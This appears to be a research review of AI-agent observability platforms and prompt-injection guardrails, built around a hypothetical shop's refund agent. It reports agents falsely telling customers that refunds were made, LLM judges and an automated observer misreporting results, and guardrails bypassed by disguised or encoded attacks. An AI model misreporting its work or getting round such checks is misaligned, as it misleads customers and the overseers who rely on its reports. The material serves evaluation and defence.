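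The shop can do better by scoring every email that leads to a refund. Suppose 800 of the week's emails do. Scoring all 800, plus 5% of the other 9,200, means judging 1,260 runs instead of 500, but those runs include every improper refund. To estimate the failure rate across all emails, the shop must count each failure from the 5% group as 20. Otherwise refunds will weigh too heavily in the estimate.

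Some companies also sample which traces they keep, which is riskier. A company that stores every trace and scores 5% can still look up the run when a customer complains, but one that keeps only 5% usually can't. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available at the start of a model call for deciding what to keep, such as the operation and the requested model, but nobody knows at that point whether the run will fail. If the software waits until the run ends, it can keep every run with an error, a long delay or a refund. Silent failures produce no error, so whether it keeps them still depends on chance.

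### What five platforms capture

| Platform | How it gets the data | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Langfuse | Its own libraries, or OpenTelemetry data | Agent, model, tool and guardrail steps, with timing, status, inputs and outputs |
| LangSmith | Wrappers and other markers in the code | Linked steps, model names, users' questions, retrieved text and messages |
| Arize Phoenix | OpenInference, Arize's tracing library | Model, tool, retrieval and agent steps, with inputs and outputs |
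| Fiddler | Logged inputs and outputs, and agent traces | Drift, performance and scores for replies |
| Honeycomb | OpenTelemetry | Prompts, responses, token use, tool calls and agent invocations |

The Langfuse row is based on how Zhang, Li and colleagues used it, and the LangSmith row on an example in Wang, Sun and colleagues' survey. Honeycomb sells general software monitoring, and in its documentation, *Instrumenting AI Agents*, it tells customers to use OpenTelemetry's conventions. Fiddler, which CrowdStrike has agreed to buy, began with predictive models, where drift has long been a standard concern. The other three were developed for language models, and a developer using them usually starts from a single trace.

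The platforms record much of the same data. The bigger practical difference is in how they name the fields, because a company whose records use one supplier's private names may have to instrument its agent again to switch suppliers. In May 2026 Groves ranked about 14 sources of tracing data by how well they followed OpenTelemetry's standard names. Pydantic AI, AWS's Strands and Microsoft's Agent Framework, which are all tools for building agents, came near the top. Groves put Langfuse and Arize's OpenInference at the bottom for converting standard names into their own, though OpenInference has a setting that writes both sets of names, according to Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance*. Groves works for Datadog, which competes with Langfuse and Arize, and the ranking doesn't measure how useful a product is.

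Groves advises ignoring claims of compatibility and looking at the raw spans. The kettle shop could do this in an afternoon or less by sending one test refund and checking that the amount, the account and the model's name all appear in the spans.

### Privacy and redaction

A platform that stores the full kettle conversation stores the customer's name, address, order and complaint several times. Each call to the model resends the conversation so far, so her email appears in all three prompts. The order record appears in the lookup's result and in the two prompts after it. If she asks the shop to delete her data, as European law often entitles people to do, staff have to find every copy, including any on the platform's servers.

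Storing runs at this scale takes little disk space. The run's 6,000 input tokens come to about 24,000 characters, so a week of 10,000 similar runs takes up roughly 240 MB. Agents with longer tasks need far more space. Zhang, Li and colleagues' runs typically had tens to a few hundred spans, and a single span from a book-writing agent was 13,802 characters long.

Redaction removes or masks sensitive text before the records leave the company. Many companies do this in the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives spans from the application and passes them on. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) covers this set-up, and *Datadog Agent Observability natively supports OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (Eom, Groves and colleagues) describes it for Datadog. Pattern rules can find card numbers, but names, addresses and medical details have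 no fixed format, and a guard model looking for them will miss some.

Redaction also hides information from investigators. If account numbers are masked, the shop can't see from the trace that a refund went to the wrong account. If prompts are removed, it can't tell whether the agent's 60 days came from an outdated policy page, a customer's email or the model itself.

As a compromise, Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool can keep a short preview of a text and a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the full text. If the shop later obtains the customer's PDF, a matching hash shows that the agent read exactly that text. But changing one character changes the hash completely, so hashes don't help find similar attacks, and a preview of the opening lines would leave out an instruction near the bottom. Hashing also doesn't protect short numbers. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million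 possible values, so a computer can hash them all in minutes and find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

The shop can often record the answer to a question instead of the data behind it. Before redaction, its code can compare the refund account with the account that paid and write "match" or "no match" on the span. This answers the question about the kettle refund without storing either account number, but it works only for questions the developers anticipated.

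For everything else, the shop needs the original text and has to decide how long to keep it. Deleting conversations after 30 days limits what a thief could steal, but the shop will have no record if a customer complains after six weeks.

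## Which failures do observability platforms find, and which do they miss?

The shop can store every trace and still not know which of its 10,000 runs a week went wrong. An ordinary alarm will pick up failures that raise an error, but silent failures raise none, so the customer may be the only person who notices them.

In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026), who both work for Metriqual, describe one of each from their tests of a gateway between applications and model providers. The loud failure began when a provider briefly returned errors. All 100 test agents retried after the same fixed wait, so their requests arrived together and hit the provider's rate limit each time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, which any error count would show.

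In the silent failure, two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and saved the result, and whichever saved second erased the other's turn. The model then answered without part of the conversation, but every request returned the standard HTTP success code. Pandey and Singh noticed only because their test also scored how well the model stayed in character, and those scores fell when traffic was heavy.

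### Refunds that exist only in the reply

A silent failure is especially harmful when the agent tells the customer that the job is done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term "false success" for runs where the agent reports a completed action, such as a refund, that the database doesn't show. Advani analysed 9,876 public runs of customer-service agents from eight model families, all with simulated customers. In retail, 47% of failed runs, or about one in ten of all runs, were false successes. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of failed runs were false successes. Other differences between the two settings may explain part of that gap.

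Many companies would ask a language model to read each run and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five prompts each and measured how well they told false successes from real ones. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished.

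A simple word-frequency classifier scored 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. But it needs labelled examples of failures, which a new business won't have. All five judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so a newer judge might do better.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports a similar result with a Mistral model as the judge. The judge labeled 99% of 660 airline and retail runs as failures, and its confidence scores ranked the runs no better than chance. A detector that read the agent's internal activations reached an AUC of 0.79, but only 0.62 on failures in which no tool had raised an error. A shop that rents its model from a provider usually can't read those activations. The agent in this study succeeded in only 64 runs, so it was far less reliable than one a shop would give its customers.

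The shop can check for this failure more simply with code that flags any run in which the reply mentions a completed refund but the trace contains no successful refund span. A text pattern or a small classifier can recognise the claim, and the code can look up the span directly. The check won't catch a refund that the payment company rejects later.

### Twenty-two incidents in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines silent failures in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results over WhatsApp and Discord. Wu, an independent researcher who built and runs the system, documented 22 incidents over eight weeks. The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks kept passing through most of them. A person found roughly 70% of the incidents by reading the output as a user would and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or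 that yesterday's analysis had never arrived. The failures had lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

In one incident, a malformed character broke a request, and the resulting error messages ended up in the material for a nightly digest. The model looked for a theme in them and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The system sent it out as a normal digest. A trace of that model call would have shown the error messages in the prompt, but someone would have needed a reason to open it.

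The 70% figure doesn't measure how well tests work in general. Wu included only incidents that had continued for a time while every automated indicator was green, which excludes faults that tests caught promptly. The sample also omits failures that nobody has noticed yet. All the incidents come from one system with one operator, who, as Wu acknowledges, may read its output more attentively than most people would.

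Wu also asked whether the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. They could not have fully caught any of the incidents, but would have given a partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15, so the checks are useful mainly for preventing known failures from recurring.

### An automated reader and its own mistakes

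*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, October 2026) reports an attempt to automate the reading. Its observer uses five fixed rules to look for signs of past failures, such as error codes in a digest. If a rule fires, a language-model judge reads the text and must support its verdict with exact quotations.

In a test, the rules caught all six known examples and raised no false alarms on four good texts, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. Even perfect checking of the text would have helped little with most of Wu's incidents, because 16 of the 24 in the enlarged collection produced no text for a user to see. In one, a job never ran because nobody had scheduled it.

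The observer then ran live for 12 days with alerts enabled and raised none. Wu had committed in advance to calling its precision undefined in that case, instead of presenting the lack of alerts as a success. It still hadn't raised an alert by 5 October, although there had been errors to find. In August, the operator had spotted two false source labels in a single digest. None of the existing rules covered them, so the operator added a sixth rule the same day.

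Wu lists ten silent failures by the observer itself during the study:

- It read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document, then reported that the document had been cut off.
- It twice accused a working duplicate filter of failing.
- On the first day that its verdicts were supposed to affect the system's quality score, the software added them too late to change it. The report still said they had counted.
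- If it failed to save its daily report, it would have recorded its status as "ok".

The observer found none of the ten during normal operation. People found most of them when they questioned its reports or audited its code. A team that adds a judge to its platform therefore has another component to monitor, and should occasionally give the judge a known bad run to confirm that it still raises an alert.

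### Finding the fault in a trace

Zhang and colleagues, who deliberately broke parts of five agent applications, also tested whether language models could diagnose the faults from the traces. They used Langfuse to record 25 runs with each of ten faults and 25 healthy runs. They removed anything that would reveal the answer, then gave condensed traces to five models and asked them to rank the likely faults and cite the steps involved. Random guessing would name the right fault about 9% of the time.

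| Model | Fault type correct | Location correct | Both correct | Healthy runs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.6% | 23% | 8% | 1 of 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.6% | 20% | 9% | 14 of 25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.2% | 27% | 16% | 12 of 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.2% | 27% | 15% | 24 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.8% | 31% | 22% | 22 of 25 |

These scores measure the models that read the traces, not Langfuse, which only recorded them. The next table shows how often the correct fault was among a model's top three guesses.

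| Fault | What went wrong | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | A tool returned an error | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Agent timeout | A request to another agent timed out with an error | 23 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Slow tool | A tool took about 15 seconds longer | 11 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Wrong agent | A task went to the wrong agent | 10 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Slow agent | Another agent's response took about 15 seconds longer | 7 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
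| Corrupted output | A tool's answer contained altered data | 4 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Wrong tool | A call went to the wrong tool | 3 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Repeated call | The agent made the same call at least three times | 2 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Guardrail bypass | A request passed that the guardrail should have blocked | 1 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Context overflow | An oversized response filled up the model's input | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

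DeepSeek-v4-pro listed the right fault for 47 of the 50 runs whose trace contained an explicit error (94%), but for only 38 of the other 200 (19%).

Several of the low scores probably understate what a platform could do. Ordinary code can count identical calls or detect that a tool took 15 seconds longer than usual, but Zhang and colleagues left comparing the models with such rules to future work. Giving the models a fault-free run of the same task also helped with faults that change a measurable quantity, raising Qwen3-14B's result for context overflow by 55 percentage points. For a real customer's request, the shop could instead compare each step with that tool's normal range.

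Seeing a healthy run didn't help the models detect the guardrail bypass. The altered guardrail recorded "pass", as it would for a legitimate request, and the models usually reported no fault. A reader has to know that the policy forbids the request to recognise the bypass. The shop could test for it by sending its guardrail a few forbidden requests each day and checking that they are blocked.

A model can also point a developer to a different fault when it is run again. When Zhang and colleagues reran DeepSeek-v4-pro, its first choice of fault changed in 48% of cases, although its average accuracy stayed almost the same.

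### TRAIL and newer models

An earlier benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), contains 148 traces from agents that researched questions online or fixed software. Specialists marked 841 errors in these traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both the type and the location of an error only 11% of the time. Deshpande and colleagues work for Patronus AI, which evaluates AI systems.

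A year later, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. The percentages are for type and location together.

| Method | Research traces | Software traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025 result) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deepchecks' method, using GPT-5.4 | 61.6% | 63.8% |

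The four models in the upper rows each read a whole trace at once, and the three newer ones did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deepchecks' method has GPT-5.4 assess each span separately and then runs further checks on the agent as a whole. This plausibly helps because some traces were too long for a model to read in one go. Models released since then may do better with either approach.

Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, so they were testing their employer's system. They define the score as the share of reported errors that match TRAIL's labels, which doesn't penalise a method for errors it fails to report. They also found the labels inconsistent. When an agent repeatedly called a tool with bad arguments, the specialists sometimes marked the model's step and sometimes the tool's, so a correct diagnosis could count as the wrong location.

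A trivial rule can also score highly at locating failures. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of their failures were runs in which the agent gave up, and by convention they labelled the point where it gave up as the location of the failure. They could replay the run and confirm a step that had put success out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance. A buyer who hears that a product locates 80% of failures should ask how often blaming the last step would have been right.

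### Three causes of a miss

When a platform misses a failure, the remedy depends on where the information was lost.

A platform can miss a failure because the system never recorded it. Suppose the shop's developers add a nightly job that retries failed refunds, but forget to instrument it. The job refunds the cracked kettle a second time, but the agent's trace still shows a single $38 refund, so no judge can find the duplicate there. Comparing the platform's refund total with the payment company's would reveal it.

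A recording tool can also fail in a way that looks normal. During the 60-day incident in Wu's first study, backups to an external disk were failing because the operating system had denied them access. It had also denied access to the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system logged as normal. The tools now record denied access separately from an empty result.

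In other cases, such as the agent's promise of 60 days for returns, the evidence is in the trace but nothing flags it as a failure. Recording more won't help. The shop needs a check for promises in the agent's replies, or a person who reads a sample of the replies.

Finally, the platform may flag a failure that nobody acts on. Suppose an alert about the 60-day promise reaches a shared inbox at 7 p.m. on Friday, and each of three employees assumes that another will deal with it. By Monday the agent may have repeated the promise to dozens of customers. Better detection would only add alerts to that inbox. The shop needs to name one person to respond, and to send urgent alerts somewhere they will be seen at weekends.

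Three alarms failed during a nine-hour outage of Wu's system. A quiet-hours setting suppressed the alerts, a second program logged a warning without sending it to anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service was working. In another incident, an alert arrived on two consecutive days but gave only a generic error code. A provider's free quota had run out, but three layers of software had removed that information from the error message.

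These losses multiply. If the shop records 90% of its failures, recognises half of those and acts on 80% of the ones it recognises, it deals with 36% of them (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). A judge that recognised every recorded failure would raise that to 72%, and the remaining 28% would still go unrecorded or unanswered. These percentages are made up, but a shop can work out its own by checking whether past complaints were recorded, recognised and acted on.

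### How many companies look?

Good figures on how many companies trace or score their live agents are hard to find. The closest independent survey is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several universities, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The researchers surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on 86 systems in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams.

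Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the deployed agents were evaluated mainly by people, with language-model judges as a supplement, and that 75% of teams used no formal benchmark. These figures don't measure how many teams store traces, and a team that relies on human reviewers may also store every trace. The researchers recruited many respondents through their own networks, and they warn against treating the results as estimates of how common a practice is.

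In a Deloitte survey cited in Wang and colleagues' review of agent logs, 21% of companies said they had a mature governance model for autonomous agents. The companies assessed themselves, and governance covers much more than tracing.

None of these studies compares incidents at companies that bought a platform with incidents at similar companies that didn't, so they provide no controlled evidence that buying one reduces incidents. Counting incidents before and after a purchase wouldn't settle the question, because a working platform uncovers failures that used to go unnoticed, which may raise the count. A fair comparison would need a measure that doesn't depend on the platform, such as the number of wrong refunds found in the payment company's records. Introducing the platform at randomly chosen branches or teams first would also help, since companies that buy monitoring tools may already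 be more careful than those that don't.

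## How do vendors' claims compare with independent tests?

Without controlled evidence that these products reduce incidents, many buyers start with the figures on vendors' websites. Few product pages give all the details a buyer needs to interpret a claim such as "blocks 95% of attacks": which product version the vendor tested, which prompts it used, where it set the detection threshold, how many harmless prompts the product flagged and whether the attacker could adapt.

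### Six claims

Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* advertises a score of 97.7% on PINT, a false positive rate of 0.16% and a delay of under 17 milliseconds. Check Point now sells this guardrail under its own name. PINT is Lakera's own benchmark. Its 3,007 English inputs include injections, jailbreaks, ordinary chats and harmless texts that resemble attacks. Lakera keeps the data private so that developers can't train on it, but outsiders can request access. In an earlier results table, Lakera (2024) scored its own product at 98.1%, Amazon's at 92.8% and Microsoft's at 84.3%, in tests run up to ten months apart.

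Lakera says it doesn't train its guardrail on PINT's inputs. But some of those inputs come from the company's private database of attacks, and its guardrail also draws on private databases. The test may therefore favour the kinds of attack Lakera knows best.

*Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study, reports much lower results for 2024 versions of the products. Lakera's guardrail detected 50.1% of the attacks among the study's 500 prompts and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the harmless prompts. When the researchers put the application's standing instructions before each prompt, detection rose to 70.9% and false positives rose to 14.0%. On an older public dataset, the guardrail detected 70.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts.

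PINT scores count harmless inputs as well as attacks, so 97.7% isn't a detection rate. A closer comparison is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless prompts allowed, which was between 72% and 85% in the three Edinburgh tests. Lakera's tool was still one of the two best overall, and the current version may do better.

Lakera's other figures vary from page to page. Lakera's *The leading security platform to secure your AI future* gives a false positive rate of 0.01% in production, while the other page gives 0.16%. For a service with a million requests a day, those rates mean about 100 and 1,600 false alarms respectively. Lakera doesn't explain on either page how it measured the rate. Elsewhere, it gives a delay of under 40 milliseconds for short prompts and up to about 200 milliseconds for other workloads. Palit and Woods measured average delays of 51 to 305 milliseconds,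 which probably include network time.

Amazon discloses less. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says the service helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, while the AWS launch announcement describes the 88% as accuracy. These are different measures, because if half the items in a test are harmful, a guardrail that blocks 76% of them and no harmless ones is 88% accurate. "Up to" also doesn't specify which setting or category produced the figure.

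AWS also advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for Automated Reasoning, a feature that checks answers against rules drawn from a customer's document. It could suit the kettle shop, whose agent once promised 60 days for returns instead of 30. AWS calls the results "provably truthful", but that depends on the document being correct. If the shop uploaded an outdated returns policy, the feature could approve a wrong answer.

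NeuralTrust, which sells guardrail models, publishes more detail. In July 2026 it reported that its jailbreak detector caught 92.0% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.3%, and gave results for three thresholds, nine languages and eight kinds of attack. It also reported detecting 99.8% of injections hidden in documents and web pages, but about 94% of those test injections came from two sources on which the detector scored 100%. It caught 81.1% of injections in pages read by browser agents.

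Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* reports that the company's detector, Gate AI, caught about 95% of injections across 16 public benchmarks, with at most one false alarm per 100 harmless prompts. The company used the same threshold for every benchmark, whereas many vendors pick the best threshold for each dataset, which requires knowing the answers in advance.

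The headline result in *Gate AI* comes from repeatedly splitting the benchmark rows into training and test sets, so near-copies of a test prompt could be in the training data. *Gate AI* also describes a second run that keeps near-copies in the same set, which is a better guide to performance on new attacks.

Deutscher reports that Fiddler says its guard models add less than 80 milliseconds to a request. Readers can't interpret that figure without knowing the prompt length and whether the 80 milliseconds is an average or a maximum.

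| Claim | Test data | Threshold | False positive rate | Version or date | Attacker | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera: 97.7% on PINT | Described; available on request | Not given | 0.16%, with no data | Not given | Fixed prompts | Palit and Woods measured 50% to 71% detection in 2024 |
| AWS: blocks up to 88% of harmful content | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | None known for text and images together |
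| AWS: up to 99% accuracy for Automated Reasoning | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Does not apply | None known |
| NeuralTrust: catches 92.0% of jailbreaks | Described; internal | 0.85 | 2.3% | July 2026 | Fixed prompts, with ten kinds of alteration | None known |
| Gate AI: catches about 95% of injections | 16 public benchmarks | One for all datasets | At most 1% | May 2026 | Fixed prompts | None known |
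| Fiddler: adds less than 80 ms | Not given | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not given | Does not apply | None known |

Claims about coverage are even harder to compare. Dreadnode advertises more than 100 tactics for breaching agents, but the number of tactics doesn't show how many weaknesses those tactics expose. In GreyZone, Dreadnode did no better than PyRIT or Promptfoo.

### When a seller tests its rivals

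Several vendors have published tests comparing their own guardrail with Amazon's and Microsoft's. The most recent academic-style example is *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the Beijing company behind DKnownAI Guard.

They drew 1,018 prompts from eight public datasets of attacks and harmful requests. They then relabelled every prompt themselves, judging that a guardrail should block 852 and allow 166.

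| Guardrail | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 of 852 (96.5%) | 150 of 166 (90.4%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) |

DKnownAI came first on both measures, but it beat Amazon by only one prompt on the harmless set and Lakera by ten on the harmful set. With 166 harmless prompts, each score in the last column has a margin of error of about five points. The order could have changed if the company's own labellers had labelled a few prompts differently.

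The results also depend on the settings. Li and colleagues counted a prompt as blocked by Microsoft's service if the service reported any harm above zero, but counted Lakera's detections only if they were high-confidence. A more sensitive setting might have raised Lakera's detection rate above DKnownAI's while also causing more false alarms.

NeuralTrust says it beat Amazon by 18 percentage points and Microsoft by 59 at matched false positive rates, but its own table gives rates of 2.3% for NeuralTrust and 0.0% for both rivals. NeuralTrust's detector therefore flagged about 250 of the 10,800 harmless prompts, while Amazon's flagged at most five.

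That difference could matter more than the 18 points. If the rates held for a service where 0.1% of requests were attacks, only about 4% of NeuralTrust's alarms would be real, compared with at least 60% of Amazon's. Raising NeuralTrust's threshold from 0.65 to 0.95 lowered its false positive rate only from 2.7% to 2.1%, so NeuralTrust would need a much stricter setting to match Amazon's rate.

NeuralTrust acknowledges that building the test around its own categories gave it an advantage. Two other vendors have published similar comparisons. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) describes a test by the security company Alice with more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages. GuardionAI's undated leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, lists eight products but gives scores for only four.

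The next table shows how Amazon's and Microsoft's guardrails did in these tests and in two others run by organisations that weren't testing their own product. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

| Test | Amazon | Microsoft | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI, 2026 | 87.2%, 10.2% | 83.9%, 14.5% | DKnownAI |
| NeuralTrust, 2026 | 74.1%, 0.0% | 33.0%, 0.0% | NeuralTrust |
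| Alice, 2025 | 46.3%, 9.8% | 27.3%, 2.8% | Alice |
| GuardionAI, undated | 5.7%, 0.3% | 27.9%, 2.4% | GuardionAI |
| Sendín (ML6), 2026 | 32.7%, 6.9% | 63.8%, 10.9% | Cisco |
| Palit and Woods, 2024 products | Not tested | 36.4%, 6.6% | Lakera |

Amazon's detection rate ranges from 5.7% to 87.2%. Amazon beat Microsoft in three tests and lost in two. Differences in test design explain some of this variation. DKnownAI counted a detection by any of Amazon's filters, including those for hate and violence, while GuardionAI switched on only the filters for injections and jailbreaks. GuardionAI also used conversations that gradually turn hostile and automated attacks that adapt to the replies. In Alice's test, Amazon had an F1 of 38.2% in French and 1.1% in Chinese, so the mix of languages could greatly affect its overall score.

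A set-up mistake, such as sending untagged input through Amazon's InvokeModel interface, could also produce a score as low as 5.7%. GuardionAI doesn't say which interface it used.

All four vendors in the table rank their own product first, as does Lakera on PINT. This can happen without dishonesty, because a company that comes third in its own test has little reason to publish the result, and developers tend to improve a product on the tests they run most often.

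### Tests of other companies' products

Some security companies test guardrails without including their own. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and promotes them in the article.

The researchers used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks from a public benchmark. Each jailbreak had already worked on at least one model. They put the same language model behind each platform, set every filter to its strictest level and tested the input and output filters separately. They finished by March 2025.

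| Platform | Jailbreaks stopped by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter | Jailbreaks stopped by the model and output filter, with no input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 96% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 95% |

The figures in the last column are high because the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks (89%). Refusals by the underlying model may also explain much of the uniformly high blocking rate that Wavestone reported for the big cloud services.

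Unit 42's most useful finding may be about false alarms. Platform 3 blocked 131 harmless prompts, 95 of them about mathematics, and stopped only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2. A company could check its own guardrail for this weakness in a few minutes. The figures for Platform 1 are less certain because Unit 42 counts 65 of the 123 jailbreaks as blocked and 51 as missed, which leaves seven unexplained.

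Lasso Security, another seller, attacked AprielGuard, a free guard model from the software company ServiceNow. Suisa and Oxenberg (2026), in *When Model Guardrails Break*, report that 42.2% of about 1,500 attacks got through. Lasso's software took basic malicious prompts and disguised them, for example by encoding them. The researchers tested the guard with no model behind it, so every miss counted as a successful attack even if a real application would have refused the request.

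The overall result is hard to reconcile with the details Lasso gives. AprielGuard detected the five disguises Lasso names between 81.7% and 100% of the time, but its overall detection rate was only 57.8%, so most of the misses must have come from other kinds of prompt. Suisa and Oxenberg also report 1,014 breaches of custom policies, which is more than the total number of attacks that got through, so some attacks must have counted more than once.

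The AprielGuard result on Lasso's attacks comes without a false positive rate, so it can't show whether AprielGuard is better or worse than a competitor. A guard that blocked every message would have let none of the attacks through. In 2024, Palit and Woods identified 13 products, including Lasso's guardrail, but could test only seven because most of the commercial vendors didn't take part.

A competitor's test can still find real failures. If Lasso gave ServiceNow the prompts, ServiceNow's developers could rerun them and fix the failures they confirmed, and buyers could test their own guardrails with prompts disguised in similar ways. A test that ranks products also needs the same prompts for every product, comparable false positive rates, and labels and settings chosen by someone with no stake in the ranking.

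### When one company owns the test and the defence

Independent testers are becoming harder to find because companies that sell defenses are buying them. CrowdStrike announced in November 2026 that it would buy Fiddler and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million, about four-fifths of it for Fiddler, according to Deutscher. Fiddler already tests agents before launch, filters their prompts and replies once they are running, and traces what went wrong.

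One buyer from outside the security industry is Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers and bought Guardrails AI in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*). Businesses that built on Guardrails AI's open-source library now depend partly on Harvey to maintain it.

Anaconda, which distributes Python tools, bought Enkrypt AI in August to add security, governance and compliance features, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). OpenAI had bought Promptfoo in March.

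Customers can benefit when one company makes both the testing tool and the guardrail. Suppose a scan finds 12 hostile emails that get past the kettle shop's guardrail. The company could turn those emails into new training examples the same day, and the shop wouldn't have to pass findings between two suppliers that might blame each other.

The same arrangement can produce a misleadingly clean report. If the vendor trains the guardrail on those 12 emails and then repeats the scan, the guardrail may pass because it has learned the test. The vendor also chooses the default attacks, the judge and the threshold for a warning, and it could lose sales if the scan makes its own guardrail look bad. The reports on these purchases give no evidence that an owner has weakened a test, but a customer would find it hard to notice if one had.

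Testing a guardrail with another company's toolkit helps, but it is hard to find a toolkit whose maker has no stake in guardrails. garak belongs to NVIDIA, which makes NeMo Guardrails, and PyRIT belongs to Microsoft, which sells Prompt Shields. Promptfoo belongs to OpenAI, which offers a guardrail that checks whether each tool call fits the user's goal (OpenAI, *Prompt Injection Detection*).

The shop could also keep a private set of attacks that no guardrail vendor has seen and run it after every update.

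### Shared tests and buying criteria

GuardBench comes closest to a neutral ranking of how well guard models classify text, because the European Commission researchers who created it don't sell guard models. But it is a fixed test, and it doesn't measure whether a guardrail protects an agent's tools.

Other well-known schemes measure something else:

- MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched AILuminate in 2024 to grade how often chat systems give harmful answers.
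- Singapore's AI Verify Foundation publishes Project Moonshot, a toolkit for running benchmarks and red-teaming prompts against language-model applications.
- OWASP's Top 10 is a list of risks. Its AI Exchange also collects guidance and testing methods, Sendín notes.
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance on how an organisation should manage risk.

Vendors often cite these lists and frameworks. Lakera says its guardrail follows OWASP's list and helps customers align with NIST's framework and meet the EU AI Act's requirements. These statements describe the product's purpose but give no detection rate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Lakera Guard* also gives no detection rate, since the registry uses yes-or-no questions about a provider's security controls. The answers could help a buyer judge how well Lakera protects customers' data, but not how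 many injections its guardrail catches.

*Cybersecurity Guardrails Assessment Methodology* (2025), from the AI evaluation vendor LatticeFlow AI, shows how much testers can disclose about their methods. It names the public datasets and the random seed used to select harmless prompts, and states what counted as a safe verdict for each of 15 guardrails. For Lakera, it also gives the exact version and sensitivity setting. In its example, a language model rejected about 25% of attacks on its own and about 99% with a guardrail. The guardrail allowed about 99% of harmless prompts. The attacks came from a public collection that DKnownAI also used, so the guardrail may have been trained on them, which would inflate its score.

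Palit and Woods suggest that an organisation such as MITRE, a US non-profit that already evaluates other security products, could persuade more vendors to take part in a shared test. Until then, buyers can run their own tests. Lakera's *Baselining Performance Metrics* explains how customers can label their own prompts and measure the detection rate, false positive rate and delay, though trial accounts limit the number of requests.

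The shop should test both guardrails on the same emails and compare their results where they disagree, because the emails on which they agree can't show which is better. Suppose they disagree on 30 emails, and guardrail A is right on 20 of them. Two equally good guardrails would split at least that unevenly about 10% of the time, so the shop would need to test more emails before paying extra for A.

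A buyer should also ask each vendor to state in the contract which version and settings produced the advertised figures, and to give notice before changing either.

### Action against false accuracy claims

Regulators have acted against exaggerated claims for other kinds of AI detector. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed settlement with Workado, which had advertised 98% accuracy for its tool for recognising AI-written text. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and that the company had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing.

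In November 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv, which makes AI-powered security scanners for schools and other buildings. It alleged that Evolv had made false claims about the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. Like guardrail vendors' claims, these combined a detection rate with a false positive rate.

Guardrail vendors could easily repeat the mistake that the FTC attributed to Workado. A score can be correct for the material in the vendor's test and still mislead a customer whose messages are different. The settlement bars Workado from making claims about its detector's effectiveness unless it has reliable evidence at the time.

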